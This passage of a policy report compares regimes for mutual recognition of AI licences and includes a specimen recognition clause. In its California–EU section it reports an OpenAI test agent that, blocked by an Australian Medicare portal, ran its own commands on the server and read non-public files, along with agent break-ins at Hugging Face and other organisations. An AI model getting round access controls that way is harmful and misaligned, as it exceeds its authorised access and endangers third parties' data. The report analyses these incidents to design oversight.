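For the first grade, assessors compare a country's laws with the FATF's 40 recommendations. They rate the country on each, from compliant, with no shortcomings, to non-compliant, with major ones (FinIntegrity). For the second, they rate, from low to high, how effectively the country achieves each of 11 outcomes that a good system should deliver. The country must demonstrate its effectiveness, according to the FATF's *Handout 5th Round Methodology*. Assessors visit the country, which can comment on their draft report. The FATF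 puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list, which warns banks and governments elsewhere.

Trager and colleagues want the IAIO to judge outcomes in a similar way. The outcomes might be that thieves do not obtain the weights of licensed models, that developers correct dangerous faults before release, and that the regulator learns of serious incidents in time to act. A host state could then tell whether jurisdiction A had a bad law or a good law that nobody applied, and ask for the right remedy.

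Trager and colleagues also report that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. That is a large increase, but it is in the first grade, which covers laws. It does not show that criminals launder less money, and Trager and colleagues concede in a footnote that the amount laundered is inherently hard to measure. It is also unclear how much of the increase came from fear of the lists, since countries may have changed their laws for other reasons.

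### Ten certificates or ninety decisions

If 10 states assess one another separately, each has 9 others to assess, which makes 90 one-way decisions. A central body would need to issue only 10 certificates. With 20 states, the figures are 380 and 20. If each assessment took 70 days, the time the FDA had for each European medicines inspectorate, the 10 states would need 6,300 days of a team's work in total, and a central body would need 700.

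But every state that relies on a central certificate also shares its mistakes. Suppose one of ten states, A, regulates badly, and any assessor has a one in ten chance of failing to notice. If a central body assesses A and fails to notice, the other nine markets all open to A's developers at once. If the nine states assess A independently, there is a 61% chance (1 − 0.9⁹) that at least one will wrongly accept it, but almost no chance that all nine will. On average, 0.9 states wrongly accept A either way.

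Separate decisions would therefore keep A's developers out of most markets, which gives A a reason to improve its oversight. A central decision does better if one state's mistake can endanger everyone, for instance by giving a terrorist access to a model that helps design a virus. The terrorist could also use the model in A, though, which reduces this advantage.

A published central verdict would make it harder for a host to present a trade dispute as a safety concern, as Washington suspected Canada of doing over the Gulfstream jets. But states might still make their own assessments. In August 2013 ICAO confirmed that India had resolved two significant safety concerns. The FAA audited India the next month and downgraded it in January 2014, according to ETV Bharat's *FAA Completes Audit Of India's Aviation Safety Oversight Standards* (2026). The FAA downgraded Costa Rica in 2019, when the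 country's official ICAO score was still 89.7%.

A central body could instead publish detailed audits and leave each host to decide what to accept. Hosts would still make the 90 decisions, but most would be quick. ICAO has made a similar choice for the regional bodies to which some states delegate safety oversight. It planned to recognise competent ones, but between 2019 and 2023 it replaced recognition with an assessment score (ICAO, *USOAP Insight*, 2026).

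Even a central body can fall behind on audits. ICAO carried out 20 audits and other reviews in 2025. At that pace, it would need almost ten years to reach all 193 members. It is considering time limits for old results but has not decided on any. An IAIO with 10 members could easily audit them all every year.

### Secrets, powerful states and a leader that stays out

An international inspector with access to the most advanced AI developers could leak their methods to rivals. Trager and colleagues try to prevent this by having national regulators inspect the developers, while the IAIO inspects only the regulators. This would keep model weights away from IAIO staff, but the IAIO also has to write standards, and that work could still expose developers' methods. If a developer in state A found a way to train models with a tenth of the computation, a threshold of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall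 to 10²³ to cover the same models, and state A might not want anyone to know why.

A could recommend the lower threshold without explaining it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, has had a similar problem with intelligence from its members. It restricts this intelligence to a few staff, makes them sign confidentiality agreements and punishes leaks. Trager and colleagues think similar precautions would help with AI but often not be enough. The IAIO would also find secret biological tests as hard to judge as any foreign institute would, which would weaken the certificates.

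Powerful states might capture the organisation. The IAEA reserves places on its board for the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI. The states with the most to lose from a strict audit would then help to run the auditor. But they might not join without such influence, and the organisation would be of little use without them. The IAEA and ICAO have had an easier task because the great powers broadly agree that fewer countries should have nuclear weapons and that flying should be safe, whereas their interests in AI differ more.

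The most serious difficulty is that a leading AI state might refuse to take part. The FAA's ratings matter because foreign airlines want to fly to the United States, but in AI, most other states want American models. If the United States declined to be certified, Britain could enforce the rules only by barring models its own banks and hospitals use. The ban on chips would put little pressure on a country whose companies design most of them.

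The arrangement would work better against a small state that offered developers an easy licence. A developer that moved there would lose its customers in the member states and its supply of chips. Certification could therefore limit the race towards the laxest regulator, even if it could not discipline the United States or China.

### Belfield's agency and the control of chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor companies and data centres, and might eventually inspect them itself. Like the IAIO, the agency would determine whether each state followed its rules, so the two proposals differ in degree. A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would forbid members to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to states that did not follow the agency's rules. Belfield models it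 on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports in a similar way.

Chips are much easier to control than products made with AI. A few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the supply, so only those countries would have to take part at first. Belfield estimates that the relevant chips make up less than 1% of all high-end chips. A registry could start with reports from six companies, including the chip designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC. States could not stockpile chips for long, because new generations soon make them obsolete.

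The proposal assumes that the best models will continue to need enormous amounts of computation. Belfield says it would be much less attractive if developers found far more efficient methods or could spread training across many small sites. Running a finished model also takes far less computing power than training one, so a state without new chips could still use a stolen or published model.

Belfield discusses three further drawbacks. The agreement would encourage smuggling, divide states into those allowed the technology and those denied it, and might antagonise China. He replies that American export controls already do these things, and that his agreement would at least offer excluded states a way to regain access. He still thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. Inspections would take even longer to arrange. The IAEA did not settle its model inspection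 agreement until the early 1970s, well over a decade after it was founded. In the 1990s, the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the biological weapons treaty because it feared for its trade secrets.

A French government commission also recommended a World AI Organization to set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. The more recent agreements between governments are far less ambitious. Neither the British-Canadian partnership of October 2026 nor the Paris call of November creates a body that could grade its members.

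### Whether trade law would allow it

A ban on AI from uncertified states would have to comply with World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements if they apply to AI, which lawyers dispute. A model that customers use over the internet is probably a service, so the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) would apply. Separate agreements cover goods, such as chips and machines that contain AI.

Article VII of the GATS allows a state to recognise licences from one country and not from another, either by agreement or on its own initiative. But the state must give other WTO members an adequate opportunity to negotiate a comparable agreement or to show that their licences deserve the same treatment. It may not use recognition to discriminate between countries or to disguise a restriction on trade. If Britain and Canada recognised each other's AI licences, South Korea could ask for the chance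 to qualify, but it would have no right to recognition. The article refers to licences for service suppliers, so it fits a licence for a company better than one for a single model.

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers rules for goods. It requires states to base their rules on international standards where suitable ones exist, and to consider accepting foreign rules that achieve the same objectives. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could supply those standards. For its standards to count as international, the IAIO would have to be open to all WTO members, so a small club of allies would not qualify.

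A state accused of breaking trade rules can argue that its measure was necessary to protect life. Trager and colleagues say WTO judges consider how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. They think well-designed controls would probably pass this test. A ban on frontier models from a state with no safety testing might well pass, but a ban on shirts designed with an uncertified chatbot almost certainly would not, because it would restrict a lot of trade without making anyone noticeably safer.

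Certifying whole countries can also shut out careful producers in uncertified ones, as a WTO dispute over shrimp showed. The United States barred shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges ruled against how it applied the ban, partly because it kept out shrimp caught by turtle-safe methods if the country of origin was uncertified. They also objected that it expected other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own. The United States then began to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness, and the judges upheld the revised measure in 2001. A careful AI developer in an uncertified state could likewise object to being excluded. Members of the IAIO could address this by letting such developers apply for a licence directly.

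The agreements also let a state take action it considers necessary for its essential security in circumstances such as an emergency in international relations. Trager and colleagues cite this exception as a further defence. In 2019, however, a WTO panel ruled in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that judges may examine whether such an emergency exists. A state that barred a model known to help with weapons would have a much better claim to the exception than one that barred every product from a country whose certificate had expired.

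## Testing equivalence between two existing AI regimes: a worked example

A state that wants to recognise another's AI regime has to compare the two sets of rules or rely on an international body that has done so. Nobody can yet compare two frontier AI licences, but California and the EU both require developers to report serious incidents. Comparing that one duty shows how much a finding of equivalence depends on the test used. The exercise is hypothetical, because California's equivalence clause covers only federal standards and neither side is known to have asked the other for recognition.

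### The two reporting duties

The European rules come from the AI Act, which creates the duty, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025, which adds deadlines. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) describes the Code as a voluntary instrument that developers can use to demonstrate compliance. OpenAI has signed the Code.

| | California | EU |
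|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What counts | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
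| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if someone's life or safety is in imminent danger | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, whichever authority is appropriate | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
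| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California requires more in two respects. A developer must report certain kinds of deception by a model even if nobody is hurt, whereas the Act's definition covers only incidents that lead to harm. California also clearly covers models that a developer uses only internally, because the developer must report whether an incident involved internal use. The Act's coverage of such models is less certain, though Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that it may apply to models never released to the public.

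The EU covers more kinds of harm. In California, if a model escapes its developer's control and only damages property, the developer must report it only if the damage exceeds $1 billion. The Act has no such threshold, and the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches. But the Act's own definition does not include those breaches, so a developer could argue that it does not have to report a break-in that causes no damage.

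OpenAI's reports don't establish how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported in Europe. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) says the company sent the Commission an incident report after thousands of its agents had used a German wiki as a noticeboard. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says it filed no formal report on an incident involving RubyGems, a code repository, and adds that the law is not entirely clear about the severity required.

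### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent used a website that researchers use to look up statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the website blocked its access to some information, the agent found a way to run its own commands on the server and read non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

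Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The dates are in Australian time, so the breach is dated 19 June, although it was still 18 June in California.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
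| 10 September | OpenAI emails an Australian inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Australian staff read the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, tell the national signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

California's law almost certainly did not require a report. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, and although the agent got around Australia's controls, there is no public sign that it deceived OpenAI. California had already decided that a larger incident, the July break-in by OpenAI agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, fell below the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI has since asked California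 to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The agent's behaviour in June would arguably fit that description.

The European answer is less clear. The agent ran commands on a government server, which looks like a cybersecurity breach, but its seriousness is debatable because Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called its impact "relatively minor" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). OpenAI could also argue that the Act does not cover an unreleased model or an incident whose only victim was in Australia. Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies even to the break-ins at Hugging Face and those by Anthropic's models at three organisations, according to a Euronews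 report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face break-in reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

If both duties had applied, and OpenAI discovered the incident on 12 August, it would have had to report by 17 August under the Code's five-day limit and by 27 August in California. It wrote to Australia 24 days after the first deadline and 14 days after the second.

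Australia might not have been told even if the reports had been on time. The European report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels. California's officials may pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, but foreign governments are not named in the statute. Only the statute's 24-hour rule might lead a developer to contact a foreign authority directly, but that rule concerns physical danger, and nobody in Australia was in physical danger.

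Both deadlines also start when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia, and 54 of those passed before it discovered the incident, so even a report within 24 hours of discovery would have removed only about a third of the delay. Regulators that want early warning have to require developers to look for incidents as well as report them.

### Three tests and different answers

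Each regime fails a line-by-line test against the other. The EU would find that California has a narrower definition of harm, a longer deadline for most incidents and a much lower maximum penalty. The European maximum is €300 million for a developer with €10 billion in turnover. California would find that the Act has no 24-hour rule and does not require reports of harmless deception, and that the exact European deadlines are in a voluntary code.

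An outcomes-based test measures whether the authorities learn of dangerous events in time to act. California's rules probably do this about as well as Europe's for an incident that kills many people, so the EU could accept them for such incidents. They fall short for a break-in that injures nobody, because the developer does not have to report it.

The incidents of summer 2026 support this distinction. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the break-ins before the public knew (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The briefings were informal and came shortly before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, so the companies may have been trying to make a good impression. But the Commission could follow up, and on 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal information requests, which a company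 can be fined for answering falsely (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

California also acted, under different laws. In November its attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under public nuisance and unfair competition law (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). A line-by-line comparison of incident-reporting rules would miss that lawsuit. An outcomes-based test should count it, because the prospect of being sued may make developers more careful. The lawsuit counts for little as early warning, since it came four months after the attack.

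If California were the host, it would probably accept most of the European regime on outcomes. It could make acceptance conditional on developers also reporting deception and warning someone within 24 hours if lives are in danger.

Essential equivalence, the EU Court of Justice's standard for personal data, is harder to apply because no court is known to have used it for AI safety. The Court treats some protections as indispensable. If a European court decided that an authority must always learn when a model escapes control and breaks into someone else's computers, California's regime would fail the test, and its rule on deception could not make up for the gap.

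The EU might fail the same standard if a Californian court applied it. The Court of Justice has required surveillance rules to be clear and precise, and the Act's threshold for a serious incident is vague and imprecise.

| Test | Would the EU accept California's reporting? | Would California accept the EU's? |
|---|---|---|
| Line-by-line | No | No |
| Outcomes-based | For mass casualties, yes; for break-ins without injury, no | Mostly, with two conditions |
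| Essential equivalence | Probably not | Doubtful, because the threshold is unclear |

The outcomes-based test gives the most useful answer here because it allows partial acceptance. The EU could rely on Californian reports of deaths and ask developers to report break-ins directly to Brussels. But this test is also the easiest to manipulate. An official could justify rejecting California's regime by defining the desired outcome as learning of every loss of control, or justify accepting it by defining the outcome as preventing catastrophe. The host should therefore write down the outcomes before it examines the foreign regime.

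### What a full licence adds

An incident report describes a past event, while a licence is a judgement about how a model will behave in use. Developers also keep changing models after release. California requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but lets the developer decide in its own safety framework which changes qualify. If a licence worked the same way, the developer would decide when a host state could review the model again.

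A series of small updates can add up to a large change that nobody reviews. Suppose a rule requires a new review whenever a model's score on a hacking test rises by more than 5 points above the previous version. If a developer releases six updates that each add 2 points, the score rises by 12 points without a review. If the rule instead compares each update with the version the regulator last tested, the third update triggers a review.

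Much of the evidence behind a licence would be secret. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised totals. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested these allegations, and the larger figure is not a count of successful attacks. If the figures are right, a foreign regulator that relied on public reports would have known of at most a third of the incidents. It would have needed a confidential channel to California's investigators to learn of the rest.

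Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no regulator can recall them, so if state A licenses the release, it in effect decides for every other state too. Europe could ground the 737 MAX quickly because the aircraft were few and easy to find. A state could order its companies to delete a published model, but criminals and people abroad would keep their copies. As Uuk notes, the EU applies its strictest duties to the most capable models, whether open or closed. Those duties help most before publication.

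Harm can also reach a state that has refused recognition or has never been asked for it. Australia had not accepted a licence for OpenAI's agent, and OpenAI had not offered the agent to customers there. A state can keep a product off its market by refusing a licence, but it cannot stop an agent on a foreign server from attacking its websites. Australia's protection depended on how OpenAI ran its tests in the United States.

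New models also arrive much faster than regulators review each other. OpenAI got clearance for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 in July 2026, then released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. At one model every two months, a developer would release 24 models in the four years that the EU may leave between reviews of a data adequacy decision, and 30 to 36 between audits of a European medicines inspectorate. California's Department of Technology must reconsider the definition of a frontier model every year from January 2027, and the developer would release six models between reviews.

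These counts overstate the problem somewhat, because a regulator's quality does not drop each time a developer releases a model. But testing teams and methods change quickly, so it makes sense to check models whenever they change substantially and to review the foreign regulator about once a year.

### A specimen recognition clause

The following clause is an illustration written for this report, and no government has adopted it. State A grants the licence and state B is asked to accept it. The numbers in the clause are judgements that negotiators could reasonably change.

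B must treat A's licence for a frontier AI model as its own if customers can reach the model only through servers the developer controls. B need not accept a licence to publish a model's weights. B must accept A's licences while A's regime achieves all three of these outcomes: its regulator finds dangerous capabilities before release, its developers protect the weights from theft, and they detect and report serious incidents in time for authorities to act. Developers must check the records of their internet-connected agents at least every 14 days. They must report to A and B within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger, of discovering that any of their models, released or not, has entered a computer system without permission, escaped their control, or contributed to a death or serious injury. Within 24 hours of receiving a report, A must warn the government of every affected state,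 including states outside the agreement. A licence covers an updated model unless the update weakens a safeguard or raises the model's score on an agreed test of dangerous capabilities by more than 5 points above that of the version A last tested in full. In either case, A must test the model again, and B may examine the results for up to 14 days before the update goes on sale in B. B may suspend a model immediately if it has reason to believe that the model poses a grave danger, but it must give A its reasons within 3 days. The suspension ends after 30 days unless B gives A evidence, in confidence if necessary, that the danger continues. Recognition lasts 12 months. At least 4 months before it ends, B must tell A which outcomes, if any, A no longer achieves, and B may refuse renewal only on that ground. If B has not decided in time, recognition continues for 3 more months and then ends.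 Whenever recognition ends, B must grant a temporary licence of 6 months for each model already in use, unless it finds that model dangerous.

The scope covers only models on the developer's servers because B can stop access to those. This puts developers who publish their weights at a disadvantage, since they would need a separate review in B. That review would achieve little if A let them publish before it finished. B could ask A to wait, but A would have to agree to that separately.

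The test assesses outcomes, so A may use different rules. Under a principle taken from essential equivalence, a state cannot make up for weakness in one basic protection with strength in another. A's excellent laboratories, for example, would not excuse poor incident reporting.

Under the notice rule, OpenAI should have found the Medicare breach by 3 July and reported it by 6 July. Australia would have known by 7 July, 65 days before it received the email. This assumes that the check would have caught the breach. Information Age reported that OpenAI's retrospective review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Software would therefore have to do most of the checking, and it would miss some incidents. If OpenAI had still not discovered the breach until 12 August, Australia would have heard by 16 August.

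OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). It later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). A 72-hour limit leaves time for only a short first report, but the developer could amend it later, as California allows. Early accounts can change. For example, Marles said in September that the agent's contacts with three other Australian websites appeared "entirely normal", but the later timeline describes a failed attempt to get non-public medical data from one of them.

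The clause requires A to warn other governments directly because a company's email can sit unread in a public inbox. A must also warn states outside the agreement because they can suffer the same harm. An affected state mainly needs to know which system the model entered and how, which should ease any concern A has that a warning would reveal its developer's secrets.

The rule on updates compares each version with the last one that A tested in full, so a developer cannot avoid review by splitting a large change into small updates. The 5-point limit is arbitrary. A test of known dangers may also miss a new kind of capability, which is one reason B keeps its emergency power.

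B can use that power without A's consent, as Europe could when it grounded the 737 MAX. It must explain itself within 3 days, rather than the 15 allowed by the aviation agreement, because hospitals may be using a model that was wrongly suspended. The 30-day limit makes it harder to use a safety suspension as a trade measure. B can offer its evidence in confidence, since publishing how a model helps with weapons might be dangerous.

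Existing users get six months to test and install another model. Aviation rules protect accepted aircraft without a time limit, but models do not last for decades as aircraft do. B would also have to put the temporary licence into its own law, so that it still applies if a court annuls the recognition agreement.

The one-year term is short enough for B to notice if A's regulator has lost its testers, and the four months' warning gives A time to correct a fault. B may refuse renewal only if A misses an outcome, so it could not let recognition expire over an unrelated treaty, as the EU did with Switzerland's stock exchange. The extra three months cover a review that runs late, as the EU's review of Britain's data adequacy did in 2025.

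If each annual review took 70 days, the FDA's limit for assessing a European medicines inspectorate, a host with ten partners would need about two full-time teams. The host could save some of that work by doing a full assessment every third year and examining only what had changed since the previous review in the years between.
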